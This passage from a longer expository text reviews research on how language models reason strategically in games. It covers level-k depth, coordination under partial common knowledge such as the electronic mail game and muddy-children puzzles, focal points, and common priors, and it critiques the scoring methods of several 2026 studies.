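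The estimates vary too much between games to describe a single ability. In one competitive game, o1 scored 4.7 and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.1. In a high-payoff cooperation game, o1 scored 0.6 and DeepSeek R1 scored 4.2. This might fit the view that models are static level-k players whose depth of reasoning depends on the type of game.

However, some of these games cannot measure depth of reasoning. o1 scored 0.1 in the basic mixed-motive game, a category that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, where every player from level 1 up defects. A score near zero there means a model did not reliably choose the action with the higher payoff, perhaps because it preferred to cooperate. High scores are also hard to compare. In each of two games, six models received the same estimate of 4.225, which suggests they had reached the top of the scale.

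### Games that can tell the levels apart

A game reveals a player's level only if different levels lead to different moves. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, turned this into a formal condition in August 2026. If a(k) is the action of a level-k player, a game distinguishes levels up to K when

a(j) ≠ a(k) for all levels j < k from 0 to K

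A game with two actions can distinguish at most two levels of reasoning, and adding actions doesn't necessarily distinguish more. Zhang and Sarkar give the example of a negotiation in which two players claim shares of a pool and are paid only if their claims are compatible. If the pool is ten coins and a level-0 player claims 7, a level-1 player claims the remaining 3, a level-2 player claims 7, and so on. An observer who sees a claim of 7 cannot tell whether the player did no reasoning or many steps of it.

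Zhang and Sarkar constructed a game, Ring 11–20, that avoids this problem up to level 9. Five players form a ring. Each picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points. A player receives 10 extra points if her number is exactly 3 less than her left neighbour's, and 3 extra points if it is exactly 7 more than her right neighbour's.

A level-0 player picks 20, the highest number. A level-1 player expects 20 on both sides and picks 17, which earns 27. Level 2 picks 14 and level 3 picks 11. Then the pattern changes. If both neighbours pick 11, going down to 8 earns 18 points and picking 20 earns 20, but picking 18 earns 21, because 18 is 7 more than the right neighbour's number. From level 0 to level 9, the sequence is

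20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13

The best response to 13 is 20, so the sequence starts again after level 9. The upward jumps make it possible to detect a model that just keeps subtracting 3, because it is right up to level 3 and then answers 8 instead of 18. The game is new, so models are also unlikely to have memorised the solution.

### When models know the opponent's level, and when they must infer it

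Zhang and Sarkar tested four models on Ring 11–20 and on altered versions of three known games. In their version of the money-request game, players request an amount from 50 to 70. In the all-pay auction, both players pay their bids whoever wins. In the Nash demand game, two players each demand a share of 20 points.

The models faced opponents whose depth of reasoning ranged from level 0 to level 9. In one condition, the prompt stated the opponent's level. In the other, the model had to infer the level and could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. Zhang and Sarkar generated these moves with the quantal response formula, after putting the payoffs of all games on the same scale. An answer counted as correct if it was exactly one level above the opponent. The table shows accuracy with the level stated, then with the level inferred from the least noisy records (λ = 10).

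| | Money request | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% / 81% | 54% / 14% | 49% / 2% | 41% / 61% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91% / 91% | 93% / 10% | 84% / 1% | 86% / 64% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89% / 90% | 88% / 14% | 88% / 3% | 71% / 66% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90% / 81% | 91% / 18% | 87% / 1% | 87% / 55% |

When told their opponent's level, three of the models usually reasoned to the right depth, even in the new game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored much lower, but its answers were within one level of the target in 91–100% of trials. Against opponents at level 4 and above, it tended to stop one step short. Zhang and Sarkar examined the chains of best responses in its written reasoning and found that each step was correct but the chains had the wrong number of steps.

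The cause may be the wording of the prompt. Up to level 3, the prompt described the opponent in ordinary language, for example as "a deeply strategic thinker", but from level 4 it used numbered levels. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of this change from that of greater depth.

In the all-pay auction and the Nash demand game, models appear to do far worse when they must infer their opponent's level of reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models have trouble inferring this level from past play, but their scoring probably explains much of the drop. It rewards the best response to the one move an error-free opponent would make, whereas a rational player should respond to the noisy record she sees.

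In the all-pay auction, players bid from 0 to 10 and the higher bidder wins 12 points. A level-5 opponent's best bid is 5, but with noisy choices (λ = 10) he bids 5 about 63% of the time, 6 about 23% of the time, and 7 or more most of the remaining time. The scoring counts only a bid of 6 as correct, but 6 earns 3.0 points on average against this opponent, while 7 earns 3.9. The models' answers in this game were within one level of the target in 78–90% of trials, as one would expect if they were allowing for the noise.

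The same problem affects the deepest level of the money-request game. In this game, a player receives her own number, plus 24 if it is exactly 2 less than the opponent's or 8 if it is exactly 1 less. A level-9 opponent's best choice is 52, so 50 is scored as correct. But he chooses 52 only about 76% of the time, so 50 earns about 68 points on average, while 70 always earns 70. The models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as a return to the level-0 default, but against this opponent 70 earns only a fraction of a point less on average than the best choice, which is 68.

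In the Nash demand game, the best response to a noisy record can be two or three levels away from the scored answer. This would explain why so few answers came close. The low figures are therefore only weak evidence that the models misjudged their opponents.

The models may have reasoned too far against level-0 opponents. They correctly identified the opponent's move in their written reasoning, but their answers went several steps past the best response to it. A model that did this against a person would lose because it overestimated how many steps ahead the person reasoned.

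Zhang and Sarkar also checked whether each model's written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about the model's own choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 40% with such a mention and 19% without one, and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 21% and 10%. But a model that reasons in levels is also more likely to give the level-k answer that the scoring rewards, so these differences don't show that such reasoning led to better predictions.

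### Playing against people

Games against people test the choice of depth more directly, because winning requires anticipating how deeply people actually reason. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 20 models play the two-thirds game against records of human players from MobLab, a platform for economics experiments. The models saw the group's averages from earlier rounds before they picked a number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 won most often, in 17% of sessions. Claude Opus 5 won 16% and GPT-5.4 won 8%.

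Huang and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the task is hard, but whether 17% is low depends on group size. It would be average in a group of six and well above average in a group of twenty. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, won about twice as often as GPT-5.4, a newer model that has one.

A separate task, in which the models chose a first-round move without any history, suggests a reason. Huang and colleagues measured the distance between the distribution of each model's answers and the human distribution. It was 19.1 points for Claude Opus 5 and 35.5 for GPT-5.4. For a model that always answers 0, this distance equals the human average, so GPT-5.4's figure is consistent with playing the equilibrium of 0 against people who average about 35. If so, GPT-5.4 reasoned all the way to the equilibrium but misjudged how people would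 play.

Models also did worse than people in a Colonel Blotto tournament that Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues ran for *Not Yet* (2026). Entries were due by November 2025. Each player distributes 100 campaign trips over nine states. Whoever sends more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. No distribution beats all others, so to do well, players have to anticipate what the others will submit.

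An even split sends 11 or 12 trips to each state. A player who expects her opponent to split evenly can give up one state and use its trips to win the other eight. Dagaev and colleagues treat each further state she gives up as another level of reasoning. At level 4, she concentrates on five states, just enough for a majority. If she gives up more, she can win only by also picking up a state that her opponent has neglected.

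In the largest tournament, 207 entries from people met 207 entries from 26 language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People took all of the top ten places and won an average of 4.63 states per match, compared with 4.37 for the models. Dagaev and colleagues classed 48% of the human entries as level 4, but only 19% of the models' entries. They classed 27% of the models' entries as level 0, compared with 7% of the human ones.

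The top ten makes the gap look larger than it was, because the best of 207 varied human entries will naturally beat a typical entry from any one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's nine entries averaged 294 points, well above the tournament average of about 207 but below the 340 points scored by the person in tenth place.

Reasoning at a higher level did not reliably raise the human players' scores. Across the three tournaments, their level-4 entries scored 34 to 44 points more than their level-0 entries, but levels 1 to 3 brought no clear gain. Entries above level 4 had a small advantage in the first tournament and lost it once language models joined. The winning level depended on what the other players submitted, and a player gained nothing from being able to reason beyond that level.

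The people in this experiment hardly changed their entries when language models joined the tournament, whereas people in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment did adjust. The difference may be due to the games. Someone who thinks language models are more rational than people has an obvious response in the two-thirds game, picking a lower number, but in the Blotto game she can't work out from that belief alone where to send her trips.

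## Puzzles and coordination games that test common knowledge

In a guessing game, a player can win without common knowledge of rationality if she judges correctly how far the others will reason. But in some coordination games, such as Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989), in which e-mails can get lost, even a hundred layers of shared knowledge cannot replace common knowledge.

### The electronic mail game

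Rowena and Colin each choose A or B again, but the payoffs now depend on whether it is an A-day (60% of days) or a B-day (40%).

| | On an A-day | On a B-day |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 1 each | 0 each |
| Both choose B | 0 each | 1 each |
| Only one chooses B | −2 for that player, 0 for the other | −2 for that player, 0 for the other |

A is the safe action because a player who chooses it never loses anything. B yields a gain only if it is a B-day and the other player also chooses B.

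Rowena learns whether it is an A-day or a B-day, but Colin doesn't. The computers send nothing on an A-day. On a B-day, her computer automatically e-mails his, his computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each e-mail has a 10% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. The players see only how many e-mails their own computer has sent.

If it were common knowledge that today is a B-day, both players choosing B would be an equilibrium, but the e-mails never make this common knowledge. On an A-day, Rowena chooses A, since B could not earn her more. If Colin's computer has sent nothing, either it is an A-day (probability 0.6), or it is a B-day and Rowena's first e-mail got lost (0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04). He therefore gives an A-day a probability of 0.6/0.64, or about 0.94. He chooses A because it earns him at least 0.94 on average, while B loses him at least 1.81.

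Next, suppose it is a B-day and Rowena's computer has sent one e-mail without getting a reply. Either her e-mail got lost, or it arrived and Colin's confirmation got lost. If ε is the chance of loss, these cases have probabilities ε and (1 − ε)ε. The probability that her own e-mail got lost is therefore

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 / (2 − ε)

With ε at 0.1, this probability is 0.53. In that case Colin has sent nothing and chooses A, so she loses 2 if she chooses B. Even if he chose B in the other case, her expected payoff from B would be 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2, or −0.58, so she chooses A, which earns 0.

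Colin faces the same problem if he has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. He thinks it more likely than not that the confirmation got lost, which would mean that Rowena has sent only one e-mail and chooses A. So he chooses A too. The same reasoning leads Rowena to choose A after two e-mails, and so on for any number. This holds even if the network loses only 1% of e-mails. The computers would then send 100 on average before one went missing, but whoever was waiting for the last reply would still think it slightly more likely that their own e-mail had been lost than that the reply had.

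The result depends on the payoffs, though. If the payoff for success were 3 instead of 1, Rowena could earn up to 0.37 by choosing B after one e-mail, and the chain of reasoning would fail at that step. Liang proves the result for any version in which the loss from choosing B alone is larger than the gain from succeeding together.

The players can also coordinate with less than common knowledge. The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced certainty with probability. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on. In this game, B is worth choosing on a B-day if the other player will choose it with a probability of at least two-thirds. Suppose a loudspeaker announces B-days and each player independently has a 95% chance of hearing it. A player who hears it knows there is a 95% chance that the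 other did too, so if both follow the announcement, the expected payoff from B is 0.95 − 0.05 × 2, or 0.85. A slightly unreliable public announcement can therefore let the players coordinate on B, which no number of private confirmations can do. In the mail game, the common belief never reaches one half, because whoever sent the last e-mail doubts that it arrived.

### What people do when a layer is missing

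Few people reason like Rowena and Colin. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, tested 802 people in a game that has the same structure but no e-mails. Two colleagues arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only her own arrival time and goes either to the canteen or to her office. They do best if both arrive before 9:00 and meet in the canteen. The outcome is almost as good if both go to their offices, but far worse if only one goes to the canteen.

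Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't rule out that her colleague will arrive at 9:00 and have to go to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time, but her colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and be unable to rule out that she arrived at 9:00. Each ten minutes earlier adds one layer of shared knowledge. A player who arrives at 8:10 knows that "we are both in time" is shared knowledge of order 4, but it is never common knowledge. Two players can be certain of never missing each other only if they always go to the office.

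In the main experiment, 680 people started with $10 each and played up to ten rounds in pairs. Players who always went to the office and said they were certain would have kept $9.80 each. If a pair went to different places, a player could lose up to $9.21 in one round, depending on how certain they had said they were. Players kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of the 340 pairs still had money after ten rounds. About half of the players went to the canteen when they arrived at 8:50, and about 90% did at 8:40. When asked afterwards which arrival time would be safe if they could agree on one in advance, fewer than 4% correctly answered that none would be.

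Bolander and colleagues conclude that people treat a few layers of shared knowledge as if they were common knowledge. In a final question, 89% said it was "common knowledge" at 8:10 that both were in time, although many may have meant the phrase in its everyday sense. Going to the canteen at 8:40 was still the better response to how people actually played, even though the pair would have done better with a different rule. If nearly everyone goes to the canteen at 8:30 and half of the players do so at 8:50, a player who arrives at 8:40 will find her colleague there about three times in four. She will miss her colleague just as often if she goes to her office.

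People are much better at recognising real common knowledge. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) told 60 people short stories about two neighbours, Edward and Sally. In the public version of one story, Edward and Sally see a car crash while gardening together. In another version, Sally's roommate tells her that there was a crash and that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know that Sally knows.

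Participants rated how certain they were that Edward had various thoughts. In the public versions of the stories, their average certainty was 88% for a thought about the event itself, 76% for "Sally knows I'm aware" of it, and 73% for a thought with six layers. Because no one can follow a sentence with 18 layers, participants were asked only whether such a belief would be justified. Sixty-three percent said yes for public events, and 23% said yes for events that only one character knew the other had seen. When 57 other people watched cartoons instead of reading stories, 89.5% said yes for a public event and 17.5% for one that each character had seen without noticing the other character.

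People apparently notice that an event is public and conclude that any number of layers would hold, rather than building the layers one by one. De Freitas and colleagues also found that people wrongly draw this conclusion about events that are not public, much as the players in the canteen game did. A language model that chose B after three confirmations would therefore depart from game theory in the same way as most people. A model that ignored the difference between a private message and a public announcement would depart from both game theory and the way most people behave.

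### The muddy children

The best-known puzzle about common knowledge has no payoffs. Some children in a group have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks each child whether she knows if she is muddy. The children all answer at the same time and hear one another's answers.

Suppose there are two children, Ann and Ben, and both are muddy. Each can see mud on the other, so both already know what the father announces, that at least one of them is muddy. But before he spoke, Ann could not rule out that she was clean, in which case Ben would have seen no mud, so she didn't know that Ben knew. The announcement makes the fact common knowledge. In the first round, both say they don't know whether they are muddy. If Ann were clean, Ben would have known that he was the muddy one,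 so Ann can infer from his answer that she is muddy. Ben reasons the same way, and in the second round both know. Without the announcement, neither child could have learned anything from the other's answers.

Suppose that Ben can see Ann but she can't see him, and that both know this. Both again say they don't know in the first round. Ann can still work out that she is muddy, because Ben would have known his own state if he had seen a clean forehead. Ben learns nothing, because Ann would have said "I don't know" whether or not he was muddy. A child who remembered the solution to the usual puzzle ("nobody knew in round one, so we are both muddy") would be right about Ann but would have no grounds for concluding that Ben is muddy.

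Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, used this kind of change to test whether language models track what others know or apply a familiar solution. They wrote 1,400 puzzles with ten characters each, based on seven stories. Three stories were classics, such as the muddy children, and four were new, such as one about gymnasts who learn which of the others have reached an Olympic final. Everyone could see everyone else in half of the puzzles, while in the rest each character saw a different random subset, which the prompt listed in a table of zeros and ones. The model played one of the characters and had to answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" in the first round where it could work out its own state.

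Only four of the nine models could solve the classic puzzle with full observation. The table gives their scores, averaged over "yes" and "no" puzzles. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always answered "yes" would score about 0.38 on the puzzles with partial observation.

| | Classic story, full observation | New story, full observation | Classic story, partial observation | New story, partial observation |
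|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The other five models (GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 24B and OLMo 3 7B) got 46–52% right on the muddy children puzzle with full observation, which is no better than guessing. This is little evidence of what they can do when they reason first, because the prompt instructed models to answer and then explain, and Gabay and colleagues scored only the first line. The four successful models all reason before answering. Claude Opus 4.6 can do so too, but it probably ran without its reasoning mode.

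With full observation, changing the story made little difference, so the successful models were not simply repeating a memorised text. They could still have used a shortcut, because these puzzles asked only about the first round in which the character could know the answer. In that round, the answer is "no" if other characters have already said that they know, and "yes" if nobody has. This rule solves all of these puzzles without any reasoning about what the characters know about one another.

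With partial observation, no such rule works, and all four models did much worse. Gabay and colleagues conclude that models have limited ability to reason about knowledge itself. But these puzzles also take many more steps to solve. The announcement was that at least eight of the ten children were muddy, which leaves 56 possible combinations. For each one, a solver has to work out what all ten children would have answered in the first round, discard the combinations that don't fit, and repeat this for the second. A model could understand the method and still make a mistake along the way. Smaller puzzles with partial observation, like the one with Ann and Ben, would show whether models fail because they don't understand the method or because they make errors in a long calculation.

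The wording may also have caused some of the failures. Ann can draw a conclusion from Ben's "I don't know" only if she knows that he can see her. The official answers assume that the other characters know the whole table, but the prompts never said so, and a careful reader could defend "I don't know" as an answer. The tables were also random except that the model's own character could not see itself, so other children could apparently see their own foreheads, which contradicts the familiar story. It is less surprising for a gymnast to see her own name on a list of results, and this might partly explain why GPT-5 did better with the new stories.

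### Playing against a copy

Puzzles test what a model can infer from what others know, but not whether it acts on that inference. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-shot, two-player games without communication. The prompt told each player that the other was running the same model, and the players had to choose their actions using this information. Two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, were recent commercial systems. The others were open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, including Mistral 7B, DeepSeek-R1 14B and several versions of Gemma and Llama.

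Most models did well when both players needed to choose the same action. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters catch a stag if both go after it, and either can catch a less valuable hare alone. On a scale where 0 is the benchmark equilibrium and 1 is the best joint result, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in this game and in one about contributing to a shared fund. Other games required the players to choose different actions, which two copies of a model fail to do if the same action is the obvious choice for both. In these games, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result.

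The title suggests that the models did better than a Nash equilibrium, but this depends on the choice of equilibrium. Sinishaw and colleagues calculate

score = (joint payoff − benchmark) / (best joint payoff − benchmark)

and use a similar formula for results below the benchmark. The benchmark is the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest joint payoff, including equilibria in which players randomise. The next table applies the formula to the A-or-B game and the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, and to a game in which each player gets 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match.

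| Game | Play | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A-or-B game | Both choose A | 1.00 |
| | Both choose B | 0.25 |
| | Both toss a coin | 0.06 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both cooperate | 1.00 |
| | Both toss a coin | 0.50 |
| | Both defect | 0.00 |
| Choosing different actions | They always differ | 1.00 |
| | Both toss a coin | 0.00 |
| | They always match | −1.00 |

In the A-or-B game, a pair can "beat Nash" by playing a Nash equilibrium, even the worse of the two obvious ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two coins score 0.5. Most open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in that game and GPT-5.6 Luna about 0.5 to 0.6, so these scores need not reflect any reasoning about the other player. (The benchmark's payoffs differ from those used here, so the comparison is only approximate.)

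The Prisoner's Dilemma scores also conflict with the usual standard of rationality. Each model was instructed to maximise its own reward, which normally means defecting, yet a pair of defectors scores 0. Cooperation can still be a best response for a player who expects a copy to make the same choice, but a model might also cooperate because its training has made it cooperative. Every model was told that it was playing a copy, so the experiment has no comparison that could distinguish these explanations or show whether this information helped at all.

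In the game of choosing different actions, two copies that receive exactly the same information and choose independently with the same probabilities can differ at most half the time when there are two actions, which gives a score of 0. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, equivalent to differing in at least 93% of two-action games, so something must have distinguished the copies. Sinishaw and colleagues write in their discussion that the players had no number to break the tie, but their methods section describes the two copies as "Players 1 and 2". If each copy saw its number, both could follow an obvious rule, such as Player 1 taking the first action and Player 2 the second, though each would have to expect the other to find the rule obvious too. This would be more impressive coordination than matching, and it would mean that the smaller models failed even though their prompts gave them a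 way to succeed.

Sinishaw and colleagues also tested the open models in teams of two or three. Most models scored below the benchmark in nearly every type of game when there were three actions to choose from. The researchers left out the two commercial models because of cost, so these results don't show how stronger models would do.

### Focal points

Players can also coordinate because one option stands out. When pairs of people have to name the same number from 1 to 100, many choose 1, 50 or 100, although any number would work equally well. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points.

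Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The first of three versions of the instructions asked participants only to pick an answer, the second to guess what someone else would pick, and the third to try to choose the same answer as a partner. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice gives 1. With four options, a group in which 70% choose one option and 10% choose each of the others scores about 2.1.

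The main comparison used open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2 and GPT-oss families. Under the first instruction, which didn't ask for matching answers, the models matched one another more often than people did. Their lead shrank when the instructions mentioned another player. In the third version, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People often pick what they like and switch to what others would expect once they need to coordinate. The models agreed from the start, probably because they had learned similar preferences from similar text, so a high score is weak evidence that they were thinking about one another.

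GPT-oss-120B did not coordinate better at higher reasoning levels either, and sometimes did worse. Its longer deliberations often ended in a rule such as taking the first option on the list, which fails when the other player sees the list in a different order. But when the prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or surpassed people on both sets of questions. They evidently had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it unprompted, much as GPT-4 predicted that its opponent would alternate but didn't act on that prediction.

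Two copies can thus agree without any chain of knowledge between them, as long as the same option stands out most to both. Whether copies share their starting beliefs is a separate question. Focal points therefore cannot show whether a model understands common knowledge. To test this, the experimenter has to hold the options fixed and change only what the players know about each other's knowledge.

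### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested language models in the electronic mail game or to have added layers of shared knowledge one at a time, though a few come close.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) has two copies of a language model play characters, such as a tailor and a surgeon, who must choose the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". In one condition, both know who the other is, and both know this. "Stitches" is the natural choice because it fits both jobs. In the other condition, the surgeon doesn't know who her partner is, but knows that the partner knows her. She might well choose "scalpel", and the tailor should expect that. The two conditions differ by only one or two layers of knowledge about who knows what.

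*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) cites earlier work in which a one-word message to all players raised cooperation in a four-player Stag Hunt from 0% to 96.7%. In its own experiments, limiting who could see the messages reduced cooperation only if the agents knew about the limit. Game theory would predict this, since players can act only on what they believe about who has seen a message. But the result doesn't show how many layers of belief the agents considered.

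A third approach uses "global games", in which each player gets a slightly noisy private signal about the payoffs. The noise prevents common knowledge and typically leaves only one equilibrium, which doesn't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) proposes using such games to distinguish models that reason about the other players from models that only extend past patterns.

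*Who Knows Who Knows?* by Tianqi Song and colleagues is the most direct proposal so far. It is a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, and reports no results. Agents explore a small grid world, work out the colour of a key and must unlock a door at the same moment. Some groups chat freely. In others, the prompt asks each agent to state its own belief, or also to state what the others believe and acknowledge what they know. The researchers would count a fact as approximate common knowledge if the agents agree about the fact and about one another's beliefs, acknowledge this to one another, and keep the same beliefs for three turns.

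These conditions can't distinguish common knowledge from a short chain of shared knowledge, because they stop at beliefs about beliefs. An agent might also write "we all know" just because the prompt asked for such statements. All messages go into a transcript that every agent can see, so the set-up already provides something close to a public announcement. Song and colleagues leave unreliable channels to future work, but adding them would turn the door task into a mail game.

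An experiment to fill this gap could use the same door with two agents. Each agent would earn 1 if they opened it together on the right day, lose 2 for trying alone, and earn 0 for waiting. One group would read a transcript that both agents know is shared. A second would exchange automatic messages, each with a 10% chance of being lost, and the prompt would tell each agent that its computer had sent 1, 2, 5 or 20 of them. A third would get the loudspeaker, with a 95% chance of being heard. Under game theory, the agents could try the door in the first and third groups but never in the second. People would probably try it in all three, at least after a few confirmations.

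The experimenter would also need to ask each agent to estimate the chance that the other will try the door, since trying is a best response only if that chance is at least two-thirds. A model that always waits may have reasoned through the layers of knowledge, or it may have recognised a famous puzzle and repeated the textbook answer. A version about buses and a canteen, with new times and a new story, would make recognition less likely.

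The right choice also depends on how the other player is likely to reason. Against a player who follows Rubinstein's argument, the model should never try the door in the second group. Against a typical person, trying after several confirmations is probably right, and a model that doesn't try because common knowledge is missing would lose a point each time.

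## Do models start from the same beliefs?

Two copies of a model can coordinate on a focal point even if they would disagree about much else. A common prior is a much stronger condition, because players who share one can disagree only if they have different information. Honest players with a common prior should therefore end up agreeing if they keep exchanging probabilities, and differences in information alone give them no reason to bet against each other.

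### How announcements lead to agreement

Aumann proved in 1976 that if two players have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. To see why, take the smallest set of states that the players commonly know to contain the true one. This set consists of whole groups of states that the first player can't tell apart. Her posterior is the same in every group, because otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge. The event's probability over the whole set is an average of these equal posteriors, so it equals her posterior. By the same argument, it also equals the second player's posterior, so the two posteriors are equal.

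Players can reach this point by announcing their probabilities in turn. Suppose there are four equally likely states, and the players are estimating the probability that the state is 1 or 4. Rowena can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}, and Colin can tell {1, 2, 3} from {4}. The true state is 1, so Rowena starts with a probability of 1/2 and Colin with 1/3.

| Announcement | What the other player learns |
|---|---|
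| Rowena: 1/2 | Nothing, because she would say 1/2 in any state |
| Colin: 1/3 | The state is not 4, which Rowena already knew |
| Rowena: 1/2 | The state is not 3, because in state 3 she would now say 0 |
| Colin: 1/2 | Nothing new, and the two agree |

Rowena gave the same number twice, but Colin learned something only the second time. Each player knew the other's posterior from the start, but that was not enough for them to agree, because Colin could not rule out state 3, where Rowena would not have known whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1.

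*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that players can also agree without pooling everything they know. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, each player sees a different one, and both estimate the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2, and neither learns anything from the other's estimate, although together they have enough information to know the answer.

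The exchange need not take long. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* showed that the number of messages two players need to agree approximately, with high probability, does not depend on how much they know. Aaronson also applies the martingale property to conversations. If Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice tells him that hers is 90%, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. In the four-state example, after Rowena first says 1/2, Colin's posterior is 1/3 in three states and 1 in the fourth, which averages to Rowena's 1/2.

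### Why a common prior rules out some bets

Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved the best-known no-trade theorem in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. Suppose that traders are risk-neutral or risk-averse, that they agree about how likely each signal would be under each possible outcome, and that no further trade could benefit them all before new information arrives. Each then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that a trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, then everyone must be indifferent to it. Strictly risk-averse traders will not trade.

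The theorem does not require a full common prior. It still holds if two farmers disagree about the chance of a drought, as long as they have already traded on that disagreement and agree about how reliable the weather forecasts are.

An example from the same article, restated here as a bet about rain, shows how much reasoning the result takes. Rowena wins a dollar from Colin if it rains, and he wins a dollar from her if it stays dry. An instrument gives a reading from 1 to 5, and both players know these probabilities:

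| Reading | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Rowena learns only whether the reading is 1–2, 3–4 or 5. Colin learns only whether it is 1, 2–3 or 4–5. If the reading is 3, Rowena gives rain a probability of two-thirds and Colin gives dry weather the same probability, so both want to bet. Rowena still wants to bet after thinking one step ahead, because Colin would like the bet whether he had seen 2–3 or 4–5, and so she seems to learn nothing from his acceptance.

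Rowena changes her mind when she reasons further. She would refuse the bet on a reading of 5, so if Colin sees 4–5 and she accepts, he can infer that the reading is 4. Rain is then likely, so he should refuse. Therefore, if Rowena sees 3–4 and Colin accepts, the reading must be 3, where the odds are even. She cannot expect to gain, so even the slightest dislike of risk makes her refuse. Two models that accepted this bet might share a prior but stop reasoning too early.

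### Must rational players share a prior?

Aumann shared Harsanyi's view that only different information justifies different probabilities, but he admitted that his own theorem could count as evidence against the view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He did not find the evidence conclusive, since such people may suspect each other of systematic errors. Aaronson describes an argument for the view. If two people's priors differ because they had different teachers, then they had the same prior before they met those teachers, and the difference comes from their experience. Hanson (2006) argues that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors.

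Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people differ in their utilities but not in their prior probabilities. Hédoin points out that different preferences can be used to explain anything, which is a common objection to allowing different priors. Faruk Gul objects in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998, reprinted in 2023) that the prior is hard to interpret. If it describes beliefs that players held earlier, nothing guarantees that those beliefs were the same. If it is only a mathematical device for describing their present beliefs, it is unclear what sharing it would mean.

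Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. He derived a common prior from two axioms: players with the same information assign the same probabilities, and they update by Bayes' rule. Hédoin objects that the first axiom already assumes the conclusion. Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, adds that an argument for sharing a prior does not show that players know they share it.

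With language models, the dispute is partly about what to call their training. If two models disagree because they learned from different text, a follower of Harsanyi can call the text private information, while a follower of Morris can say that the models have different priors. In an experiment, it is practical to define a model's prior as the belief it holds before it reads anything specific to the game.

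### Stated and unstated priors

In the urn experiments, GPT-4 usually adopted the prior stated in its prompt, while GPT-3.5 usually did not. But most games state no prior about the other players, so each model has to supply its own. Testing whether a model adopts a stated prior doesn't show whether different models, or copies of one model, would supply the same prior.

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) comes closest to measuring models' starting beliefs. In its trust game, player A has $10 and sends some of it to player B. The amount sent triples, and B decides how much to return. A model's prior here is the fraction of the tripled amount it expects B to return before it has seen anyone play.

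Yan and colleagues estimated this prior by iterated learning. They chose a starting fraction, such as 0.9, and generated five past transactions from it. The model saw these and predicted the fraction that B would return next time. They then generated five new transactions from this prediction and showed them to the model in a fresh conversation. Each chain of predictions ran for 30 rounds. Because each round passes on only a little evidence, the starting fraction gradually loses its influence and the predictions come to reflect the model's own expectations. They ran 270 chains for each of 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026.

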